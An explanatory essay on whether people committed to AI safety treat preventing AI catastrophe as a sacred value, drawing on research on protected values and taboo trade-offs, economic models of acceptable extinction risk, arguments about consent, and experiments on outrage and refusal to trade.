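# Do people committed to AI safety treat it as a sacred value?

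## What a sacred value is, and why the question is asked about AI safety

A sacred value is one that its holder will not trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. Human life, religious faith and the right to vote are common examples. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied such values since the 1990s, mainly in disputes over land, religion, abortion and the environment. Critics often compare people who work to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) to a religious movement. Many of these people fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The comparison has raised the question of whether they treat preventing that outcome as sacred or only as very important.

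Suppose a campaign worker offers a voter $50 for her ballot. She refuses, and she refuses just as firmly at $5,000. Asked whether selling ten ballots would be ten times as bad as selling one, she says both are simply wrong. The offer also makes her angry, though no money has changed hands. Her reactions show the three main markers, or observable signs, of a sacred value: refusal to trade, quantity insensitivity and outrage.

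Refusal to trade has an exact meaning in economics. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a person would accept for a given amount of another. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has a finite exchange rate between money and danger, even if he never works it out. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) calls sacred values "protected values" and describes their exchange rate as infinite, meaning that no amount of the other good makes up for any loss of the protected one. For AI, the rate might be a number of dollars per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk. Someone who held the matter sacred would refuse any amount of money for any increase in that risk. But nobody can live by an infinite rate all the time. The paper points out that people who say they would never trade life for money still cross the street to pick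 up a large check, despite the small risk of being killed.

Quantity insensitivity means judging a large violation or benefit much the same as a small one. People who hold forests sacred tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. A related sign is consequence insensitivity, when people say they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial.

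Outrage includes anger, harsh judgments of the offender's character, contempt, and a wish to punish both the offender and anyone who tolerates the offence (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000, *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*). It can start before anyone acts, because considering the trade is itself an offence. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) explains why with the example of a parent who works out what a child is worth in dollars. Most people think that parent has already failed as a parent, even if the answer is a very large sum.

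### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

It matters whether a choice involves a sacred value on one side, both sides or neither. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) describes a manager who must choose between improving poor working conditions and investing in new production facilities. If the manager holds workers' safety sacred, this is a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against an ordinary good. Another manager's choice between improving the same working conditions and cleaning up severe pollution is a tragic trade-off, with a sacred value on each side. A routine trade-off involves no sacred value, as when someone weighs the salary of a new job against the longer commute.

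People can describe a decision about AI as either a taboo or a tragic trade-off. A company that accepts some risk of extinction for the sake of revenue makes a taboo trade-off in the eyes of anyone who holds human survival sacred. A government that accepts the same risk to get cures for fatal diseases sooner makes a tragic one, because lives are at stake on both sides. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who meet a taboo trade-off with outrage often go along with it once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Anger at one version of a proposal is therefore weak evidence that a person would reject every version.

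### Where the idea comes from

In his work on taboo trade-offs, the psychologist Philip Tetlock treats people as defenders of a moral order. He and his colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance". They also warn that a community's declared values are only stated preferences, which its members' choices may contradict, and this warning applies to any study of a movement.

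In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca start from the individual decision-maker. They propose that these values are absolute rules about actions, and they derive the other signs from that. If felling a forest is wrong in itself, the size of the forest matters less. The rule also applies specifically to the holder's own actions, so someone who holds forests sacred may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even when the purchase would not affect any trees.

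Scott Atran, an anthropologist, studies what people will suffer for sacred values. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) describes "devoted actors", who hold values they will not negotiate and whose identity has merged with that of their group. This merging, called identity fusion, is a feeling of oneness with the group that predicts willingness to make extreme sacrifices for it. His opening case is the Spartan force at Thermopylae, which by legend refused every offer to save itself.

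None of this explains why people would treat the things they value most so rigidly. The economist Robin Hanson proposes an explanation in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (2023), which collects 68 reported correlates of treating something as sacred and tries to account for most of them with two ideas. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that sacred things bind a group together through a shared view of them. The second is construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about nearby things in detail, with attention to drawbacks and obstacles, and about distant things in terms of a few simple principles.

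Hanson argues in an earlier essay, *Sacredness as Unity Induced Abstraction*, that groups view sacred things from a distance so that their members can agree about them. In his view, groups care more about pursuing a sacred thing together than about pursuing it well. A patient, for example, sees her own treatment up close while her friends see it from a distance, so they will tend to judge it differently. To agree with them about medicine, she has to view her own case from a distance too. She then stops calculating, trusts the doctors and classes treatments as good or bad instead of comparing their cost-effectiveness. Hanson believes that Americans do this, and that it is why the United States spends 18% of its national income on medicine even though, by his estimate, the last dollars bring almost no health benefit.

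Hanson's account is a conjecture that fits a list of observations, and he has not tested it by experiment. It also leaves out the possibility that shared reverence keeps people doing work that nobody would do well for pay alone. *Beware Sacred Cows* lists, among the correlates of sacredness, the beliefs that sacred things should not have money prices and that people should feel them more than think about them. If Hanson is right, one sign that a community had sacralized AI risk would be a dislike of putting numbers on it.

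Sacralization is the process by which a concern becomes a sacred value for a person or group. Leaders sometimes encourage it deliberately. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman gives the example of Iran, whose leaders campaigned to persuade the public that having nuclear weapons was a sacred matter of national autonomy.

### Who is committed to AI safety, and to what

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, donors and activists who work or donate to prevent catastrophe from AI, but who agree on little else.

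Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to detect when they don't. Many work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which build the systems they worry about. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good with limited resources. Its funders and staff compare AI with pandemics, malaria and factory farming when deciding where to put money, so their job includes judging how much progress on one problem is worth relative to progress on another.

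People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, are much more pessimistic. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. They want governments to prevent that by international agreement. Pause AI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises lawful protests calling on developers to stop training the most powerful systems until they can show that the systems are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

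A finding about one of these groups may not hold for another. For example, a member of Stop AI might refuse even to consider a comparison that a grant-maker makes every week.

People committed to AI safety could also hold different things sacred. For some it might be the outcome of avoiding extinction, and for others a rule against building superintelligence. Someone who held the outcome sacred would accept no sum of money for a higher risk of extinction, but might still favour building superintelligence if convinced that this would lower the total risk, for instance by preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Someone who held the rule sacred would refuse even then. Research on protected values suggests that the rule is more likely to be held sacred. Baron and Leshner describe people with a sacred value for forests as less willing than others to destroy one forest in order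 to save several, and conclude that the act of destroying is what matters to such people.

Loyalty to the cause would look different from both. It would show in anger at a colleague who joins an AI company or expresses doubts in public, and it wouldn't require a firm view of the size of the risk. The nearest concept in the literature is identity fusion, in which the self merges with a group, though here it would merge with a cause as well. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) measured both fusion with a cause and sacred values among people with opinions on gun or abortion rights. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.66 across six studies, so a person can score high on one and not the other, and an angry post about a former ally could come from either fusion or a sacred value.

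### The charge of religion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared some thinking about AI risk to religion in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". His impression is that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He writes that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He exempts the many people who have thought soberly about the risks for years. In a footnote, he also criticizes optimists, whose prophecies of salvation he finds as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

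The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström counts himself among the people Amodei is describing. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the description a strawman and singles out the complaint about science fiction. Amodei himself expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Häggström asks how anyone is supposed to discuss an ambition like that without sounding like a science fiction nerd. Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei attacks anyone who speaks too plainly or says things that might seem weird.

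Häggström has a point about the vocabulary. Amodei's essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer prepares to meet aliens, and calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" for the species. If such language were a sign of religious thinking, Amodei's essay would show it too. But Häggström does not answer the comparison with religion itself, and both men have a stake in the dispute. Amodei runs a company that builds the technology, and Häggström thinks that such companies may cause his death before he turns 65.

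Neither the charge nor the reply is evidence of whether people committed to AI safety show the markers of a sacred value. A person can predict that doom is inevitable and still be willing to trade safety for other things. Religious language is also a poor guide, because sacred values can be secular. Tetlock and colleagues give racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy as examples. Amodei comes closest to describing a marker when he criticises the attitude that "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake!" Someone who meant that literally would refuse to trade safety for anything else. But he quotes nobody who holds this attitude, and a person who only thought the stakes were enormous could talk the same way.

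To test this directly, a researcher would have to offer people committed to AI safety actual trades, vary the amounts and record their responses. Almost no one has done so. The studies that established the markers of a sacred value covered other causes, and most of the evidence on AI safety is indirect, because people gathered or published it for other purposes.

Even if people committed to AI safety treat it as a sacred value, the danger could still be real. Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, admits to holding a sacred value himself. He wants governments to make carmakers switch to electric cars, would rather not let voters decide the matter, and says he no longer believes in considering the other material consequences. His commitment grew out of the belief that humans are changing the climate, which is true regardless of how he treats the policy. Likewise, someone who refuses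 every trade-off involving extinction risk from AI could be right about the size of that risk, while a colleague who weighs such trade-offs using precise estimates could be badly wrong about it.

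## Telling a sacred value from a very large stake

A donor offers to give $1 million to any cause an AI researcher likes if she approves a product release that would slightly raise the risk of human extinction. She refuses. She may hold human survival sacred, in which case she would not accept any amount of money for any increase in that risk. Or she may have decided that $1 million is too little for this increase. Or she may think that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on people who have not consented to it. She would refuse in each case, and might sound equally indignant, so the donor would have to change the terms of the offer to find out which reason she has.

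Unlike someone who holds a sacred value, someone who objects to a risk of human extinction only because the loss would be so large will accept it for a large enough benefit. Let K be that loss in dollars, p the added probability of extinction, and B the benefit in dollars. She will accept the risk once B is greater than K × p. Because K is finite, she will also accept it for a given benefit if p is small enough.

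### The price of a basis point

US government agencies routinely value each life that a safety policy would save at about $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, K, the total for the 8 billion people alive today, is $80 quadrillion. A 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction then costs $8 trillion, or $1,000 per person, and a one-in-a-trillion risk costs $80,000 in total.

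Someone with this stake turns down $1 million for a basis point. She would also turn down $1 trillion, as would a person who holds survival sacred. But she accepts the one-in-a-trillion risk for $1 million, which is more than twelve times what it costs, while the person with the sacred value still refuses. The exact value of K hardly matters here. The $10 million figure is American, and people in poorer countries have less money to give up for safety. But if K were a tenth as large, the tiny risk would cost $8,000, and her answers to the two $1 million offers would stay the same.

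People also refuse small risks because they expect more to follow. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a company willing to accept a 2% risk of extinction for one AI model would presumably accept it for the next model too, and so would its competitors. With a 2% risk each time, humanity's chance of survival falls below half at the 35th release. A person who rejects a generous offer for a single release may be considering the risk of the whole series.

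### When the stake includes the far future

The one-in-a-trillion offer works as a test only if K includes few people beyond those alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10¹³ stars and 10 billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at once. At $10 million each, K becomes 10³⁰ dollars, and a one-in-a-trillion risk costs a million trillion dollars. Someone who accepts these numbers refuses the donor's $1 million because the risk costs far more, but she gives the same answer as a person with a sacred value.

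She can reach the same conclusion by counting only future people on Earth. Häggström cites a more modest estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ such people, which still puts the cost of a one-in-a-trillion risk at $100 billion.

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed in developing technology. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay wastes only a small fraction of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

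Bostrom named a rule of thumb, maxipok, in 2002 and defended it again in 2013, and it sets the same priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* restates the rule as saying that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A person who followed it to the letter would never accept a lower probability of an OK outcome in exchange for money, comfort or faster progress, so she would look as if she held survival sacred.

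The reasoning behind the rule is still a calculation, because the conclusion changes when Bostrom changes the inputs. In the same 2003 paper, he considers someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If those people have no chance of living to see the benefits of space settlement, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. Bostrom calls preventing it very important for such a person, but "not completely dominating", and puts it in the same range as fighting poverty and disease. If they do have a chance, speed also matters, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives miss out on it. This person then has to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of a catastrophe, a problem Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

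Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "reckless" if it implies that any sure benefit is worth giving up for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. On such a theory, it might be right to give up 100 more years of certain life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer one. Many people find that absurd, and some of them treat very small probabilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends doing so on the grounds that our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish such probabilities from one another.

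The donor's test would be unreliable if people rounded the risk down to zero. A person with an astronomical K would then accept the $1 million, and a person who holds survival sacred might too. A stated refusal may not be firm either. When Baron and Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, the exercise weakened some of those values.

### Trades in which the size of the stake cancels out

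A test that works even when K is astronomical offers a benefit that grows with K. Suppose an AI system adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction from AI but removes two points of extinction risk from other sources, for instance by making engineered pandemics easy to stop. The loss is 0.01 × K and the gain is 0.02 × K, so the system is worth building whether K covers 8 billion people or 10²³. Someone with a finite stake would build it, and so would someone who follows maxipok. Someone who treats a rule against building superintelligence as sacred would refuse, even while agreeing that refusing makes extinction more likely.

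That trade doesn't detect a person who holds survival itself sacred, however, since she can accept it to lower the total risk.

To tell a sacred value from a very large stake, a researcher could offer people a better future in exchange for a higher risk of having none. *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 paper by William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Guive Assadi, contains an example of this kind. In it, governments could form a strong world government that would cut extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. A 99% chance of a future at full value is worth more in expectation than the certainty of a future worth 95% as much, so a person with a finite stake keeps the 1% risk, however large she thinks the future is. A person who holds survival sacred has to choose the world government.

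MacAskill and Assadi would keep the risk. They reject maxipok because they think futures can differ enormously in value even when humanity survives, and they want people who care about the long term to work on improving the future as well as on preventing extinction. So at least some people who consider the stakes astronomical are willing to accept some extinction risk in exchange for something else. Their example isn't a perfect test, because many people also hold political freedom sacred. A better survey question would make the future 5% less prosperous, without involving dictators.

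Both trades also depend on the respondent believing the numbers. A person who privately puts the added AI risk at ten points will refuse to exchange one point for two, and she will be right to, given her estimate. Researchers also can't carry out such a trade for real and watch what people do. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012), which examined whether people process sacred values as rules about right and wrong or as costs and benefits, reports the same problem for sacred values in general, because a laboratory can seldom make the outcomes happen.

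### What economists recommend when nothing is sacred

Economists have calculated how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth, using models in which everything can be traded off against everything else. Their results are a useful benchmark because, when such a model implies that a risk isn't worth taking, a sacred value can't be the reason.

In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says that he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. A planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected welfare, decides how long to run the AI. The planner measures welfare with a function that economists use widely:

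u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and ū is a constant that makes life worth more than death, which counts as zero. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, though more and more slowly. When γ is above 1, welfare can never exceed ū, however high consumption goes.

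The planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is 10. A year of life for an average American is now worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

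With γ at 1, the multiple doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, a 57% increase in consumption is enough, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target multiple falls from 10 to 5. Americans have already passed that, so the planner never turns the AI on.

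In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk that the planner should accept for each of three benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
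| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, the planner turns down infinite wealth if the risk of extinction is 3%. But the planner accepts the same offer at 2.5%, and accepts ten times that risk if people get to live twice as long. The planner therefore doesn't treat survival as sacred, although the refusal alone would suggest it, since no sum of money could change the answer. According to Jones, longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so they don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In B > K × p, B can therefore have a ceiling when the benefit is money. A person who refuses any amount of money for a large risk may simply have a γ of 3. To show a sacred value, she would also have to refuse when the risk is small and when the benefit is something other than money.

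Caring more about the future can make the planner accept either less risk or more. When Jones gives future years much greater weight, the planner with γ at 3 accepts a risk of only 0.9% for infinite consumption alone. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the planner accepts 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of the increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

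Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people consider the extinction risk worse, and that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. Someone who shares that view will reject gambles that Jones's planner accepts, even without holding a sacred value.

The same approach can justify very large spending on safety. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could eliminate up to half of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. An activist could therefore use an ordinary cost-benefit analysis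 to support spending a sixth of the economy on AI safety, even though the demand would make her sound like a zealot.

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) would sacrifice much more. The paper calculates what share of consumption people should give up, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from an AI that would otherwise make everyone rich. With γ at 1, the share is about 70% or more in every scenario considered, and 87.5% in the central case, where the economy grows by 30% a year. That sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at that growth rate consumption would return to its original level in about seven years.

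They also calculate how much risk the planner should tolerate if nobody can remove it. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and with γ at 2 it is about one in 87,000. These limits are close to refusing any risk, but much of the strictness comes from how they set up the welfare function. In their model, life has zero value at a consumption level of 1, which they interpret as bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure in their formula raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, but lowers the willingness to pay much less, from 87.5% to about 80%.

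So the models give stronger support for making large sacrifices for safety than for refusing almost all risk. They also leave open whose preferences should count. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### Consent

For some people, the main issue is who decides. Häggström introduces it with the example of a taxi passenger travelling with the two people closest to him. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. One difference, he writes, is that the driver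 asked first, whereas Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people whose lives he might be risking.

The taxi story is a weak argument for a consent principle, though, because the driver does ask for consent. The passenger refuses because five minutes isn't worth a 1% chance of death, which is how someone with a large but finite stake would reason.

Häggström reasons the same way when he changes the odds. He would not object to the manoeuvre, or to releasing GPT-5, if the chance of killing everyone were 10⁻³⁰. At one in a million, he calculates an average of 8,000 deaths and wants that number to weigh heavily. But he does not declare such a risk forbidden on that calculation alone, and he does not say how large a benefit would justify it. A person with a sacred value would refuse the risk whatever the benefit, whereas Häggström is evidently willing to weigh one against the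 other.

Häggström's discussion of consent is also more moderate than the taxi story suggests. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström recognizes that this can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single objector could stop any large project and technological progress would halt. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wants this even if the technology turns out to be safe, because it would still transform work and society.

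To test whether consent is what matters to someone, a researcher can change whether people have agreed while keeping the risk and the benefit the same. Suppose a respondent objects to a company's proposal for a system with a one-point risk of extinction and large medical benefits. The researcher then adds that every country has held a well-informed vote and that large majorities approved. If the respondent objected only to the lack of consent, she should now withdraw her objection. If she holds survival sacred, the vote should make no difference. If she weighs risks against benefits, the vote should matter only if it changes her estimate of them, for instance by convincing her that people want the benefits more than she had thought.

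Häggström would pass part of this test, because he wants a vote and holding one should remove one of his complaints. But he puts the current risk in double digits, and he concludes that building ever more powerful AI is impermissible without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He does not say whether an informed majority could make a 10% risk acceptable. The most natural reading is that he considers the stake large but finite, and has a separate view about who is entitled to risk it.

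A stricter consent principle can be hard to tell from a sacred value. A person who insists on everyone's agreement will never get it, because future people and young children can't vote. In practice she will refuse every trade, but for lack of consent rather than because she thinks survival can never be traded. Her principle is also open to the objection that people who would die of diseases AI might have cured have not consented to a delay. She can reply that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, but many people who weigh costs and benefits reject that distinction.

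### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that the respondent believes the stated numbers and does not round tiny risks down to zero. The money goes to a cause she supports, and all the added risk comes from building superintelligence. In the first three trades, nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent.

| Reason for refusing | $1 million for a one-in-a-trillion risk | One point more AI risk, two points less of other extinction risk | One point more extinction risk, a future 5% better | A trade she has refused, after those exposed agree to it |
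|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is sacred | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Still refuses |
| A rule against building superintelligence is sacred | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Still refuses |
| Large finite stake, counting people alive today | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Still refuses, unless her estimates change |
| Large finite stake, counting astronomical numbers of future people | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Still refuses, unless her estimates change |
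| Nobody may impose the risk without consent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

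## What experiments on other causes show about the markers

In most experiments on sacred values, students answer questions about forests, dolphins, child labour or the sale of organs. In a few, Israelis and Palestinians answer questions about land and rights that both sides claim. None of the experiments concerns AI, but they show how strongly the markers correlate and how often people without a sacred value show them too. If such people often ignore quantities, for example, ignoring them is weak evidence that a campaigner holds something sacred.

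### Refusal to trade

In the five studies reported in *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca asked people several questions about each of several values, or asked how much they would pay to prevent some harmful action. When people refused to trade a value, they also tended to ignore quantity, to feel a moral obligation, and to care about their own part in the harm as well as about the result. They got angrier at the thought of a trade, and they more often denied that anyone needed to make one. The pattern held even when participants could not tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so a wish to show commitment can't be the whole explanation.

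These correlations don't show whether the other signs come from refusing to trade or only from caring a lot. Lim and Baron tried to separate the two by questioning 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States in 1996. The students judged 20 actions, such as logging old-growth forest, exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and spending more on a son's education than on a daughter's. For each action, they could say that they did not oppose it, opposed it unless the benefits were great enough, or opposed it under any circumstances. Lim and Baron counted only absolute opposition as a sign of a protected value. The table gives the share of students who agreed with four further statements, and how angry the issue made them on a scale from 1 to 7.

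| Statement | Not opposed | Opposed unless the benefits are great enough | Opposed under any circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in a company or government that does this is wrong | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| Anyone who claims that this is necessary is only acting in their own interest | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| This would still be wrong in a country where nobody objected to it | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 43% | 50% | 36% |
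| Anger (1 to 7) | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

Students who opposed an action absolutely were a full point angrier about it than students who had no objection, while conditional opponents were no angrier. The absolute opponents also said they felt more strongly about the issue, by about the same margin, and the conditional opponents did not. Strong feeling could therefore explain the anger, so the result does not fully support Lim and Baron's conclusion that anger goes with absoluteness and not merely with strength of opposition. Someone with a huge but finite stake in an issue would also have strong feelings about it.

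Absolute answers are also very common. They made up 54.5% of the answers Lim and Baron collected, and in Baron and Leshner's first experiment, 50 students in Philadelphia gave them 57% of the time. The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a local river. A student gives up nothing by saying "never" to an interviewer. The answers also partly follow local custom. In Lim and Baron's study, 37% of the Americans were absolutely against banning offensive art, compared with 9% of the Singaporeans, whose government had banned such works in the past.

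A refusal is better evidence when the person gives something up by refusing. Sloman describes an experiment in which the political scientist Timothy Ryan offered people extra money if they let the researchers donate to a lobby group that opposed their position. Relatively few people with strong moral convictions took the offer. But Ryan measured moral conviction, which a person can have without holding an absolute value. Someone who weighs trade-offs might also give up a small payment to keep money away from an opposing lobby.

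In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) asked people to choose between acting and doing nothing in environmental scenarios. People with protected values preferred to act, and they were more likely to feel a duty to act than a prohibition against it. This differs from Baron's theory, which treats sacred values as rules against doing certain things. So a sacred value could lead someone to demand that a government do something, as well as to turn down an offer.

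### Outrage at the thought of a trade

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them to judge 14 kinds of deal. Five were ordinary purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services. The other nine were deals most Americans consider off limits, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers combined the parts of outrage they measured into one score from 1 to 7, which averaged 4.48 for the off-limits deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones.

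The libertarians hardly reacted to the sale of votes or organs, but they were angry at "moral busy bodies" who wanted to restrict such deals. Although only 12 libertarians took part, the result suggests that outrage depends on what a person's community forbids. Effective altruists are used to comparing lives with dollars, so they might stay calm at a proposal that would appal a protester, but their calm wouldn't prove that they hold nothing sacred.

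The same experiment tested for what Tetlock calls moral cleansing, which means reaffirming one's values after contact with a taboo idea. The researchers asked half of the students before they read the list of deals, and the other half afterwards, how willing they were to help a campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who were asked before reading the list averaged 4.35 out of 7, and those asked afterwards averaged 5.68. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to the Marxists, who were keen to help either way, or to the libertarians, who thought that selling adoption rights was a good idea.

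In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who has to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. The operation will cost the hospital $1 million, which Robert could otherwise spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very hard and thought about it for a long time. The table gives their average outrage at him, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

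| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Participants were thus more than twice as outraged at Robert when he saved the boy after long thought as when he saved him at once. Other participants read a tragic version, in which Robert has one liver for two dying boys. In that version, long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 4.37 when he decided quickly and 3.18 when he took his time.

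People don't need to hold a sacred value to be angry when Johnny is left to die. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a cost-benefit analyst would also tell the hospital to pay for the operation. The anger at Robert's hesitation is more revealing, because Johnny lives in both cases and only the deliberation differs. Tetlock and colleagues see Robert's offence as the same as that of a parent who prices a child: "to compare is to destroy". But people may also infer from his hesitation that he probably puts a low value on children's lives, since he struggles to find an obvious answer, and a cost-benefit analyst could hold that against him too.

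The hospital story also produced moral cleansing. Participants who read about the $1 million were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read about the two boys (4.88 against 4.06). They were most willing when Robert had thought for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues admit a simpler explanation, that the story may have convinced readers that hospitals needed more help.

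### When a better offer makes people angrier

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) found many people in the West Bank and Gaza who got angrier at a deal as it improved. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. Every participant opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some rejected them no matter how much their people would benefit, and the researchers called these participants moral absolutists. They included 46% of the settlers on the issue of giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the right of return, and roughly four in five refugees on the right of return.

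Each person judged one version, chosen at random, of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state, without taking in any refugees. A sweetened version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A symbolic version instead had the Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them. The students judged similar deals. In one, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and the sweetened version added $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years.

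As an economist would expect, money made people who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession, by contrast, roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students and cut intense support for a violent response among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. The concession changed little in practice, since the settlers' basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, and it did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

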